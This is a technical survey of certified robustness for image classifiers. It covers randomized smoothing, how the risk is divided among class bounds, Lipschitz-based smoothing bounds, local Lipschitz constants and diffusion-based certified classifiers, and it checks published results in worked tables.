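The full formula needs a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on the runner-up's probability to hold simultaneously. As printed, the LVM-RS algorithm assigns the full risk α to each class's bound, so the combined risk can exceed α. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) examines how to divide the risk.

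They argue that assigning a risk of α/2 to each bound is not enough, because the runner-up class isn't known in advance and the vote counts of the classes depend on one another. Their appendix describes a counterexample in which intervals built with too little correction cover all the true probabilities less often than promised. They consider the Bonferroni correction the safe choice, which gives each of c classes a risk of α/c. On ImageNet, with α = 0.001, this risk is one in a million per class.

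The objection is wrong about the radius, because the certificate does not need every interval to be correct. It needs a valid lower bound for the candidate top class, which is chosen on a separate batch, and an upper bound at least as large as the true runner-up's probability. For the upper bound, we can compute one for every rival at risk α/2 and use the largest. The true runner-up is a fixed class, though unknown, and the largest bound can be too small only if the bound for that class is too small, which happens with probability at most α/2. With the lower bound also at risk α/2, the total risk is at most α for any number of classes. Voráček had already made this argument for votes in 2024, noting that the most-voted rival has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high.

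The class partitioning method in the 2025 paper by Delattre and colleagues is valid too, but more cautious than necessary. It uses a first batch of 100 noisy copies to sort the classes into groups. The top class and the runner-up each get their own group, and all other classes share one. As long as the shared group has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves the class with the most votes out of it and into a separate group. It then draws 10,000 fresh copies and splits the risk equally among the groups' bounds. A group's total probability is at least as large as that of any member, so the highest upper bound covers every rival. On ImageNet the method usually ended with three to five groups, so the risk is divided by that number instead of by 1,000.

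Suppose an ImageNet picture's top three classes get 50%, 20% and 15% of 10,000 votes, and the others share the remaining 15%. The method would normally form four groups. At σ = 0.5, the different ways of dividing the risk give these radii:

| Division of the risk | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Simple formula, whole risk on p₁ | none |
| Full formula, α/1,000 per class | 0.179 |
| Full formula, α/4 per group | 0.187 |
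| Full formula, α/2 per bound | 0.188 |
| Full formula, probabilities known exactly | 0.210 |

Most of the benefit comes from simply using the full formula. Grouping recovers nearly everything that the Bonferroni correction loses, but the simpler division into halves does too.

Delattre and colleagues tested partitioning on 500 ImageNet images with a noise-trained ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, and they report the results only as curves. They say the Bonferroni version did well at large perturbations, the simple formula did well at small ones, and partitioning balanced the two. Judging by the formulas, the opposite should hold at the extremes. The Bonferroni version uses the full radius, which should help most near zero, where the simple formula abstains. Its correction should reduce the radius most near the sampling ceiling, which drops from 1.60 to 1.50 at this noise level.

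Their summary of the other noise levels fits the formulas better. The Bonferroni version did better than the simple formula with more noise and worse with less. Partitioning stayed close to the better of the two and did best in intermediate cases, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They did not compare partitioning with the α/2 division.

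## The 2024 bound for a smoothed network that is already Lipschitz

In the variance analysis, the base classifier's Lipschitz constant L helped to explain why some networks need fewer samples, but the certificate did not use it. A separate theorem in the same paper by Delattre and colleagues gives a certificate that does. Smoothing alone limits the slope of a smoothed score to 1/(σ√(2π)), and a base classifier reaches that limit when its score jumps from 0 to 1 at a plane. A network with a known L cannot jump like this, so a smaller limit should hold.

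Let the base classifier's score for one class lie between 0 and r (for a probability, r = 1) and have Lipschitz constant L. The theorem states that the smoothed score then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L·erf(r / (2√2·Lσ)).

Here erf is the error function, and erf(*a*/√2) is the probability that a normal variable falls within *a* standard deviations of its mean.

### Reflecting the noise

The proof starts from Stein's lemma, by which the slope of the smoothed score along a direction u of length 1 is E[h(x + Z)·t]/σ². Here h is the base score, and t = u·Z is the component of the noise along u. Now reverse that component and leave the rest of the noise vector alone. The reflected vector Z′ is exactly as likely as Z, because Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the lemma holds for Z′ too, with −t in place of t. Averaging the two versions gives

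slope = E[t·(h(x + Z) − h(x + Z′))] / (2σ²).

The slope now depends on a difference between two base scores, and two facts limit that difference. No two scores can differ by more than r. The two noisy inputs are also only 2|t| apart, so their scores differ by at most 2L|t|. Therefore

slope ≤ E[|t|·min(r, 2L|t|)] / (2σ²).

Working out this average over t gives the erf formula.

The worst case is a score that is 0 on one side, climbs with slope L until it reaches r, and then stays there. The ramp where it climbs is r/L wide. With x at the ramp's midpoint, the difference between the scores always equals min(r, 2L|t|), so no smaller constant is valid for the same L, r and σ. The smoothed score's slope at x is the average of the base score's slope over the noise. Since the base score has slope L on the ramp and 0 everywhere else, this average is L times the probability that a noisy copy of x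 lands on the ramp. A copy lands there when t is within r/(2L) of zero, which happens with probability erf(r/(2√2·Lσ)).

A probability is at most 1, so the bound never exceeds L. The probability also cannot exceed the ramp's width times the peak of the normal density, (r/L)·1/(σ√(2π)). Multiplying this by L gives r/(σ√(2π)), the bound from smoothing alone. The new bound is therefore never larger than either of the old ones.

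Take L = 4, σ = 0.12 and r = 1. The ramp is 0.25 wide, so it extends 0.125, or 1.04σ, on each side of its midpoint. A noisy copy lands on the ramp with probability 0.702, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 4 × 0.702 = 2.81. This is smaller than both the network's own constant of 4 and the 3.32 that smoothing alone gives.

The constant that Salman and colleagues printed can be halved for any base classifier, although Delattre and colleagues attribute the halving to the Lipschitz assumption. Nothing in the proof is specific to classifiers, and Delattre's 2025 doctoral thesis, *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, lists the result among those on the Weierstrass transform.

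### The noise level with the largest gain

The next table keeps L = 4 and r = 1 and varies the noise.

| Noise level σ | Constant from smoothing alone | Constant from the new bound | Reduction from the better single bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.98 | 3.95 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 3.99 | 3.15 | 21% |
| 0.12 | 3.32 | 2.81 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1% |

With very little noise, nearly every noisy copy of the midpoint stays on the ramp and the constant remains close to L. With a lot of noise, the ramp is so narrow by comparison that it might as well be a jump. The gain is largest where the two single bounds are equal, L = r/(σ√(2π)), which gives

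σ* = r / (L√(2π)).

Below σ*, the better single bound is L, which is constant in σ. The new bound falls as σ rises, so the gap widens. Above σ*, the smoothing bound is better and falls faster than the new bound, so the gap narrows. At σ*, the new constant is L·erf(√π/2), or about 0.79L, a reduction of 21%. Since the radius is the margin divided by a multiple of the constant, the same margin certifies a radius 1/0.79 times as large. Delattre and colleagues report this 26.6% gain as about 26%.

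This maximum is the same for every network, but reaching it requires a base network that is already about as flat as the noise would make it. At σ = 0.5 and r = 1, L must be about 0.8. At σ = 0.25 and L = 100, the reduction is less than a hundredth of a percent. The theorem therefore barely helps for ordinary networks whose only known Lipschitz bound is a huge product over layers.

The 26% also depends on averaging leaving the margin unchanged, which it often doesn't. Suppose there are two classes and the score for the correct one is a ramp with L = 4. An input 0.125 from the decision boundary is at the top of the ramp, with a score of 1, and the ordinary Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 0.125. That is the true distance, so no certificate could improve on it. Noise of σ = 0.1 lowers the score to 0.84, and the new bound certifies only 0.108. At 0.25 from the boundary, the Lipschitz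 certificate still gives 0.125 because the score has stopped rising, whereas the smoothed score is 0.98 and the new bound certifies 0.152. The combination can help only where the base score rises more slowly than L allows. Brau and colleagues describe networks called signed distance classifiers, which are designed to leave no room for this improvement because their score equals the distance to the boundary.

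### What the total mass controls

Class weights normally add up to 1. Delattre and colleagues let them add up to any chosen number r, called the total mass, which is also the largest weight a single class can have. They compute the weights with a version of sparsemax that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every r, so applying it to an L-Lipschitz network gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Hardmax can't be used here because it is discontinuous and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

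The mass acts as a ceiling on the margin. If the top two raw scores differ by less than r, sparsemax preserves the difference exactly, and otherwise it reduces the difference to r. Raw scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 show the effect:

| Total mass r | Class weights | Margin | Constant from smoothing alone, at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 1.5 | 2.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
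| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Lowering r from 3 to 1.5 halves the smoothing constant without reducing the margin. Lowering r further reduces the constant and the margin in proportion, so the radius from smoothing alone stays the same. The radius from the new bound shrinks, because its constant falls more slowly than r does. If all the noisy copies of an image had the same gap between the top two scores, the new bound would certify the largest radius with r equal to that gap. But images have different gaps, and r has to be the same for all of them.

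The paper reverses this condition in one place, where it says that an r no larger than the network's largest margin will not reduce the margin. The last row of the table is a counterexample. As the paper says elsewhere, an r at least as large as the margin does not reduce it.

Only the ratio of r to L affects the radius. Multiplying every score by 3 triples r, L and the margin, which leaves the radius unchanged. A network with L = 5 and r = 3 is therefore equivalent to one with L = 1.67 and r = 1. If the first network's mass r were 1 instead of 3, its margins would be cut to 1 while its Lipschitz constant stayed at 5.

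### The test on a 5-Lipschitz network

Delattre and colleagues tested the bound on CIFAR-10 with a small network of Sandwich layers, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023 and which guarantee a chosen Lipschitz constant by design. They used L = 5 and r = 3, and trained the network with noise of σ = 0.4.

The 2024 bound applies to the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, rather than of each score separately. Two lists of nonnegative weights with total r can be √2·r apart, so the worst-case ramp is √2 times as high. The constant becomes L·erf(r/(2Lσ)), and the best noise level becomes r/(L√π), which is 0.339 here. At that level, smoothing alone gives a constant of 5, equal to L, while the new bound gives 3.95. The certified radius is the margin divided by the product of √2 and the constant. The table shows certified accuracy. Both smoothed methods used 10,000 samples and α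 = 0.001.

| Method | Seconds per image | ε = 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant alone | 0.004 | 40% | 33.57% | 27.18% | 24.59% | 13.65% | 9.15% |
| Smoothing alone | 0.9 | 47.9% | 31.99% | 28.17% | 27.86% | 6.42% | 0.0% |
| New bound | 0.9 | 52.56% | 46.17% | 39.09% | 35.08% | 21.9% | 13.53% |

The new bound does better at every radius, by 11 to 12 percentage points at a radius of 0.25. But it takes 225 times as long as the deterministic certificate and adds a risk of error from sampling. Delattre and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that the random method is inherently better.

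The zero in the middle row follows from the formula for the radius. No margin can exceed r = 3, so smoothing alone cannot certify a radius above 3/(5√2), or 0.424. The new bound raises this limit to 0.537. The deterministic method has no such limit because it evidently uses the raw scores without sparsemax. Its 9.15% at a radius of 0.5 requires margins of at least 3.54, which is more than 3.

### A mismatch between two rows

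According to the paper, the two smoothed methods use the same network, noise and radius formula. If they differ only in the constant, each image's radius under the new bound is its radius under smoothing alone divided by 0.79, so the new bound's certified accuracy at ε should equal that of smoothing alone at 0.79ε.

For ε = 0.25, the matching radius is 0.197. Smoothing alone certified 31.99% at 0.19, and certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so it certified at most 31.99% at 0.197. The reported figure for the new bound is 39.09%, so the check fails. It also fails at ε = 0.28, where the matching radius is 0.221 and the new bound's reported figure is 35.08%. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, sampling error is too small to explain a gap of seven points.

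The last column below reverses the calculation, which may show where the problem is. It estimates what smoothing alone should have scored by interpolating between the new bound's results at the matching radii.

| Radius | Smoothing alone, as printed | Smoothing alone, as implied by the new bound's row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 47.9% | 47.8% |
| 0.19 | 31.99% | 40.2% |
| 0.25 | 28.17% | 31.6% |
| 0.28 | 27.86% | 28.1% |

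The printed values in the smoothing row match the expected ones almost exactly at the ends but not in the middle. The 31.99% and 28.17% are close to the values expected at 0.25 and 0.28, one column further to the right, so a copying error is plausible. The 10.9-point gain in certified accuracy at 0.25 overstates the theorem's contribution whether or not the row was miscopied. If it was, the smaller constant raised certified accuracy by about 7.5 points. If the row is correct as printed, the smaller constant can explain at most 3.8 points, and the remaining seven or more came from some unreported difference between the two runs.

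The smaller constant explains only part of the new bound's lead over the deterministic certificate. With its constant cut to 3.95, the deterministic certificate would have reached about 33% at a radius of 0.25, still six points short of the new bound. Averaging must therefore have enlarged some margins, perhaps because the network learned from noisy images. At 0.5, the same calculation gives the deterministic certificate about 16%, more than the new bound's 13.53%, which suggests that the ceiling on the margin weakens the new bound at large radii.

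### Against the probit radius

A more serious weakness is that the smoothing-only baseline used the linear radius, although Cohen and colleagues' probit radius had been standard since 2019 and needs no Lipschitz constant. The probit radius applies here once the weights are divided by r, which puts them between 0 and 1. The table compares the three radii at the test's settings, ignoring sampling error and assuming that a single rival class has all the weight not given to the top class.

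| Top class's share of the weight | Linear radius, smoothing alone | Linear radius, new bound | Probit radius, smoothing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.086 |
| 80% | 0.255 | 0.322 | 0.285 |
| 90% | 0.339 | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| 95% | 0.382 | 0.483 | 0.557 |
| 99% | 0.416 | 0.526 | 0.787 |

The new bound beats the probit radius only while the top class has less than about 90% of the weight. Like the older linear bound, it makes no allowance for the smoothed score levelling off as it approaches its limits. With a probit baseline, smoothing alone would have no ceiling of 0.424. Ten thousand unanimous votes at this noise level certify a radius of 1.08, so the 0.0% at a radius of 0.5 says little about what smoothing can do without a Lipschitz bound. (Delattre and colleagues derived a version of the bound in probit form in 2025.)

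Both radii are valid for the same smoothed classifier, so a certificate can use the larger one. Another version of the 2024 paper compares smoothing alone with the combined method on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples. Smoothing alone uses the probit radius, and the combined method uses the larger of the two radii.

| Method | ε = 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant alone | 60.61% | 52.98% | 38.32% | 0.49 |
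| Smoothing alone, probit radius | 60.93% | 53.65% | 41.03% | 0.73 |
| Larger of the two radii | 62.58% | 56.58% | 43.76% | 0.75 |

The combination gains 2.9 points over this baseline at a radius of 0.25 and 2.7 points at 0.5, and its average certified radius is about 3% larger.

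## The 2025 attempt to use local Lipschitz constants in the smoothing radius

The probit radius ignores the base classifier's Lipschitz constant L, and the 2024 radius uses one slope limit for every value of the smoothed score p, so even the larger of the two leaves information unused. In 2025, Delattre and colleagues derived a radius that depends on both L and p, in the same paper that introduced class partitioning. They hoped local Lipschitz constants would make this radius useful for ordinary networks, but they could only estimate those constants.

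### The shifted ramp

As in the proof of the probit bound, the task is to find the base score that makes the smoothed score steepest along a direction u when p is fixed. The base score must now also be L-Lipschitz, so it cannot jump. The worst case is the ramp from the 2024 bound, which was centred on x, shifted so that its average over the noise equals p.

Let s be the distance from x along u. The ramp is 0 up to s₀, climbs with slope L, and stays at 1 from s₀ + 1/L onwards. Its average equals p when

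p = 1 − L·∫ Φ(s/σ) ds, integrated from s₀ to s₀ + 1/L.

A root-finding routine solves this for s₀. The slope of the smoothed ramp is L times the probability that a noisy copy lands on the sloping part, so

slope of p at x ≤ L·[Φ((s₀ + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s₀/σ)].

Dividing by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) gives a limit on the slope of the probit, which takes the place of 1/σ.

Delattre and colleagues use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from control theory, to prove that the ramp is optimal. A shorter proof starts by averaging the base score over all the noise components perpendicular to u. This leaves a function g of s alone, which still lies between 0 and 1, is L-Lipschitz and averages to p. If h is the ramp, then h − g is at most 0 before the sloping part and at least 0 after it. On the sloping part, h − g never decreases, because h rises as fast as g is allowed to. So h − g changes sign only once, from negative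 to positive, and the rest of the direct proof of the probit bound applies unchanged, showing that no permitted base score gives a steeper smoothed score than the ramp.

Take L = 4, σ = 0.12 and p = 0.7. Solving for s₀ gives −0.1993, so the sloping part runs from 0.199 behind x to 0.051 in front of it. A noisy copy of x lands there with probability 0.615, so the slope of the smoothed score is at most 4 × 0.615 = 2.46. Dividing by φ(0.524) = 0.348 limits the slope of the probit to 7.08, compared with 1/σ = 8.33. The certified radius is 0.524/7.08, or 0.0741, which is 18% more than the 0.0629 that σ·Φ⁻¹(p) gives.

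The theorem takes the largest such limit over a ball around x, because p changes as the input moves. Delattre and colleagues evaluate the limit only at x and treat the result as an approximation. This is harmless for the simple radius, because the prediction can change only if the score falls to ½, and the limit shrinks as the score falls, from 7.08 at p = 0.7 to 7.04 at p = ½.

The probit is not even necessary. At every value of p the smoothed ramp has the steepest slope possible, so no other L-Lipschitz score can fall from p to ½ over a shorter distance. The smoothed ramp equals ½ when the input is at the ramp's midpoint, so the certified radius is simply the distance from x to that midpoint:

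radius = −s₀ − 1/(2L).

In the example, this is 0.1993 − 0.125 = 0.0743. The radius is tight because the ramp is a permitted base score. The table compares it with the earlier radii for L = 4 and σ = 0.12, ignoring sampling error.

| Smoothed score p | Probit radius | Radius from the 2024 bound | 2025 bound, slope taken at x | Distance to the ramp's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
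| 0.7 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.142 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| 0.99 | 0.279 | 0.174 | 0.311 | 0.322 |
| 0.999 | 0.371 | 0.178 | 0.404 | 0.423 |

The gain shrinks relative to the probit radius as p approaches 1. The ramp is never lower than a jump placed at its upper end, so the midpoint can lie at most half the ramp's width, or 0.125, beyond the probit radius, while the probit radius grows without limit. The relative gain falls slowly, from 18% at p = 0.7 to 14% at p = 0.999. With the slope taken at x, it is only 9% at p = 0.999, because that version applies the steep limit at x to the whole descent.

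Increasing the noise shrinks the gain much faster. At σ = 0.5, the same ramp is only half a standard deviation wide, so it is almost indistinguishable from a jump and increases the radius by about 1%.

### Two classes with different constants

When the runner-up's score is known too, the limits on the two probits' slopes can differ. Call them L₁ for the top class and L₂ for the runner-up. Over a distance r, the top class's probit falls by at most L₁r and the runner-up's rises by at most L₂r. They cannot meet within

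radius = (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) / (L₁ + L₂).

With both constants equal to 1/σ, this is Cohen and colleagues' two-class radius. The 2025 paper has a different formula:

radius = ½·(Φ⁻¹(p₁)/L₁ − Φ⁻¹(p₂)/L₂).

The two formulas agree when L₁ = L₂. Otherwise, the paper's formula averages the distances at which each class's probability alone could reach ½, but the two probabilities may become equal at some other value. Suppose p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.16, L₁ = 8 and L₂ = 4. The probits are 0 and about −1, so the paper's formula gives a radius of 0.125 and the standard argument gives 0.083. After a move of 0.1, the top class's probit may have dropped to −0.8 and the runner-up's risen to −0.6, so the prediction can change within the radius given by the paper's formula.

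The error is harmless if both limits come from the theorem with the same L and σ. The runner-up's score is then at least as far from ½ as the top class's, so its limit is at least as large, and the paper's formula gives a radius that is slightly too small. For p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.1, with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the formula gives 0.1258 instead of 0.1263. Replacing each σ·Φ⁻¹ in Cohen and colleagues' full formula with the signed distance to the ramp's midpoint avoids the error and gives 0.127, compared with 0.108 from smoothing alone.

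### Where a local constant has to hold

A local Lipschitz constant can certify robustness only within the region where it holds. For an unsmoothed network, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore caps the certified radius at the radius of the ball on which the constant was computed.

For smoothing, L must hold over a much larger region, because the smoothed score at x depends on the base classifier's outputs at noisy copies of x. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, a noise vector has a length of about 6.65, and rarely differs from that by more than 0.3. Delattre and colleagues estimated their local constants in balls of radius 0.15, which contain practically no noisy copies. A network could be flat within 0.15 of the image and jump everywhere else, and its smoothed score could still be as steep as smoothing allows.

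This is a more serious obstacle than evaluating the theorem at a single point. The paper's title mentions local Lipschitz continuity, but the theorem uses the base classifier's global constant, and only the constant of the smoothed probit is local. A constant valid in a ball of radius about 7 would nearly suffice, with a small allowance for noisy copies that land outside the ball.

The proof requires only that g, the average over the perpendicular noise, be L-Lipschitz, so the network can be steep in places if its slopes are small on average. But g would have to meet this condition for every direction u and at every input within the certified radius, which is hard to establish from samples.

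### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The main experiment used LiResNet, a residual network with controlled Lipschitz constants, trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.5 and smoothed with σ = 0.12. Delattre and colleagues certified 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. They plotted certified accuracy with the usual two-class radius and with the Lipschitz-adjusted radius, and compared both with accuracy under a 40-step gradient-based attack. The adjusted curve is closer to the accuracy under attack. They call the adjusted radius an approximation that helps explain the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and say that estimated local constants cannot be used for certification.

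Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A gap between them can come from a loose certificate, too few samples or a weak attack. In this experiment the attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly, so according to the paper, the accuracy under attack is probably somewhat too high.

Sampling also explains part of the gap. The experiment used Bernstein's allowance and divided the risk α = 0.001 among ten classes. Even if the scores never varied, the lower bound on p₁ could not exceed about 0.9977, which limits the ordinary radius to 0.34. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 4, the adjustment raises that limit only to about 0.37. Certified accuracy is zero beyond that radius, however robust the classifier is.

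Maho, Furon and Le Merrer found a far larger gap in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022). They attacked smoothed ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet images with three methods that use only the predicted class. The perturbations these attacks needed were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. The certificates are less loose than this factor suggests, because each attack had at most 2,000 queries and no access to the network's weights. The randomness of the votes also disrupted the attacks' searches for the decision boundary. Using fewer noisy copies per prediction made the attacks less successful, but it also makes the certified radii smaller.

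*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) isolates the loss due to the certificate by comparing a noise-based certificate with the perfect one for the same smoothed classifier. The perfect certificate is the lowest probability of the correct class that any permitted attack can produce. For a half-space base classifier, the ordinary probit certificate is already perfect, so any loss depends on how much the actual network differs from a half-space. A small L is one such difference, but so is a curved decision boundary, which the Lipschitz adjustment does not account for.

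### What noise training does to the constants

Delattre and colleagues also estimated local constants for networks trained at several noise levels, using gradient ascent to look for the steepest change near each image. The table compares these estimates with the product of the layers' constants. The last column, calculated from the theorem, shows how much the radius would grow for p near ½, where the relative gain is largest, if the local estimate held everywhere and the smoothing noise matched the training noise.

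| Network | Training noise σ | Local estimate | Product over layers | Gain in radius at the same σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 | – |
| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 | 2.4% |
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 | 1.1% |
| LiResNet | 0.50 | 4.8 | 6 | 0.7% |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ | – |
| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 1.03 × 10¹² | 0.4% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² | 0.1% |
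| ResNet-110 | 0.50 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ | 0.05% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ | 0.3% |

Noise training makes both networks much flatter near the test images. At σ = 0.5, the local Lipschitz estimate for ResNet-110 falls from 235 to 19. The product bound does not fall with it, and at σ = 0.25 the bound is more than 100 times as large as without noise. For LiResNet, the estimate and the bound stay within a factor of 1.7 of each other because its layers were designed to keep the product close to the true constant.

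Judging by the last column, better local bounds would probably do little for ordinary smoothing. Even after a network trains on noise of a given σ, its transitions between classes are so narrow compared with that noise that they are almost jumps. The experiment got a visible improvement by training at σ = 0.5 and smoothing at σ = 0.12. With that combination and L = 4.8, the gain for LiResNet is about 13%. For ResNet-110 with L = 19, it would be 0.8%, even with a proof that the estimate holds at every noisy input.

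LiResNet doesn't need a local estimate. If its product bound of 6 is a valid upper bound, it applies everywhere, and the theorem gives a sound certificate with a gain of about 8% at σ = 0.12. Most of the benefit is therefore available without local constants, but only for a network built to be Lipschitz.

### Local bounds that come with a proof

Gradient ascent can miss the steepest place, and a certificate needs a proved upper bound. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, obtained one by looking for neurons that cannot change within a given ball:

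1. Propagate an interval of possible values through the network to find the range of each neuron's input over the ball.
2. If a ReLU neuron's input is never positive, its output is always zero, so delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it.
3. Multiply the largest singular values of the reduced matrices.

Deleting rows and columns cannot raise a singular value, so the result is at most the global product. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 5, but only through neurons that are off throughout the ball, and stretches everything else by at most 2. Deleting the rows and columns for those neurons lowers its factor from 5 to 2.

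Huang and colleagues also gave each ReLU a learned upper limit, so that its output was constant for large inputs as well as negative ones, and trained the network to have more constant neurons. On CIFAR-10, with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (0.14) rose to 54.3%, from 51.3% for the best earlier method. Applying the bound to the earlier method's network without retraining gave only 51.8%. With a different activation function, the method reached 60.7%, compared with 59.2% for the best competitor. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the largest network, with ten layers, reached 23.4%.

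Even without noise or sampling, a gap remains between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The network with 54.3% certified accuracy classified 64.8% of images correctly under a 100-step attack at the same radius.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds a trained network's matrix of slopes directly, by propagating linear upper and lower limits backwards through the layers. Its constants are for ℓ∞, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any one value. On CIFAR-10, the average bound was 18,638 for a four-layer network, compared with 1.7 million for the product, and 1.05 million for a six-layer network, compared with 365 million. Switching to ℓ2 could reduce a constant by at most a factor of √3072, or about 55. The four-layer network's bound would still be above 300, far from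 the single-digit values at which the smoothing radius grows noticeably. Shi and colleagues say that residual networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult for the method.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, bound local ℓ2 constants by solving a small optimization problem for each layer in turn, which lets them handle fully connected networks of up to 70 layers with 120 neurons each. They used a 30-layer network with five inputs to test how the bound depends on the size of the region. In balls of radius 1/25 or less, their most accurate version came close to the slope at the centre, which no valid bound can go below. They recommend global methods for large regions, where the local bound is close to the global constant.

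That fits poorly with smoothing, where the region must contain the noise. In a ball of radius 7 around a CIFAR-10 image, interval bounds like those of Huang and colleagues would probably leave few neurons constant, and the local bound would lose most of its advantage. Exact methods scale even less well. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mixed-integer programming gives exact local constants only for small networks.

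Local bounds matter most for transformers, because standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound that depends on the attention scores, whereas earlier local bounds used only the sizes of the inputs and weights. For smoothing, such a bound would have to cover the attention scores of all the noisy copies as well as those of the clean image.

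## Models built to be both Lipschitz and noisy, 2023 to 2026

Because useful Lipschitz constants are so hard to prove for ordinary networks, several groups from 2023 on built models whose smoothness follows from their design and added noise as well. They classified images with diffusion models, mixed an accurate classifier with a certified one, or put noise inside Lipschitz-bounded layers. (A 2026 "hybrid" smoothing method for image-and-text inputs mixes two kinds of noise, not the two certification methods.)

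### Classifying with a diffusion model

Diffusion models that accept a class label as a hint about what a noisy image shows can classify images without further training. One adds noise to an image, has the model restore it under each label, and picks the label whose restorations are closest to the original. The label "cat" should help the model restore a picture of a cat more than "truck" does. Denoise-then-classify smoothing, by contrast, passes the restored image to a separate classifier.

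Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that such a classifier is Lipschitz. Let h(x + sZ, y) be the restoration of an image x under label y after adding noise of level s, and let D be the number of coordinates. The score for class y is the negative of

E‖h(x + sZ, y) − x‖² / D,

averaged over many noise levels with weights w(s). The input x enters this expression as the centre of the noise and again as the target of the restoration. Stein's lemma limits the effect of moving the centre, just as in the linear bound for a smoothed score, because the error per coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Moving the target adds a small term. The Lipschitz constant of each score is therefore at most the average over noise levels of

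(w(s)/s)·(√(2/π) + 2/√D).

The second term should not be divided by s, but the first is twice as large as necessary, so the bound stays valid at the noise levels that matter. The network's weights do not appear in the bound. The constant comes entirely from the noise the classifier adds internally, so this Lipschitz certificate is itself a smoothing certificate.

It certifies very little because the lightest noise levels dominate its Lipschitz constant. Restorations from light noise help accuracy, but at s = 0.01 the factor 1/s is 100. Chen and colleagues calculate that no image can have a certified radius above 0.39, and the average they measured was 0.0002. Equal weights raised the average to 0.009, and dropping every noise level up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156. They warn that dropping those levels may make the classifier less robust in practice, since it then receives only noisier images.

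To get larger radii, they smoothed the classifier a second time, with Gaussian noise of level σ on the input, and used the probit radius. The base classifier must now recognise noisy images. Their best version handles each noisy copy in three steps:

1. Restore the copy once without a label.
2. Add further noise to the copy at many levels above σ.
3. Restore the results under every label, and vote for the label whose restorations are closest on average to the image from step 1.

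The table shows certified accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with the best σ at each radius. DensePure, an earlier method, denoises each copy several times and passes the results to a separate classifier.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Denoise, then run the original diffusion classifier | 68.8% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
| New classifier, 100 noise levels | 80.7% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
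| New classifier, 1,000 noise levels | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

At a radius of 0.5, the new classifier reached 70.7%, about six points more than DensePure. Its lead is much smaller at larger radii. Chen and colleagues also list 52.4% at a radius of 0.75 for Horváth and colleagues' ensemble, and 38.0% at 1.0 for a single network trained to maximize its certified radius. With 512 images, differences of two points or less could be due to chance. But the new classifier used only 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth of what the others used, which lowers its radii somewhat.

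Most of the gain must come from the way the classifier compares restorations, and using 1,000 noise levels instead of 100 adds another 1.5 to 3.7 points. The diffusion model accounts for little of the gain. When Chen and colleagues used their own diffusion model in the denoise-then-classify method, it certified 76.6% at radius 0.25 and 41.0% at 0.75, well below the new classifier. The Lipschitz theorem accounts for none of the gain, because every figure in the table uses the probit radius.

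An appendix argues that a Lipschitz base classifier would allow a tighter certificate, but that a formula for it does not seem feasible. Delattre and colleagues had already published such a formula in 2023, but it would not apply here because the base classifier outputs votes, which jump at its decision boundaries.

Certifying one image with 10,000 copies, 100 noise levels and ten classes takes 10 million passes through the diffusion model, and the best row of the table takes 100 million. The paper prints figures ten times larger than its formula gives. Without the second layer of smoothing, one classification at 100 noise levels takes 1,000 passes.

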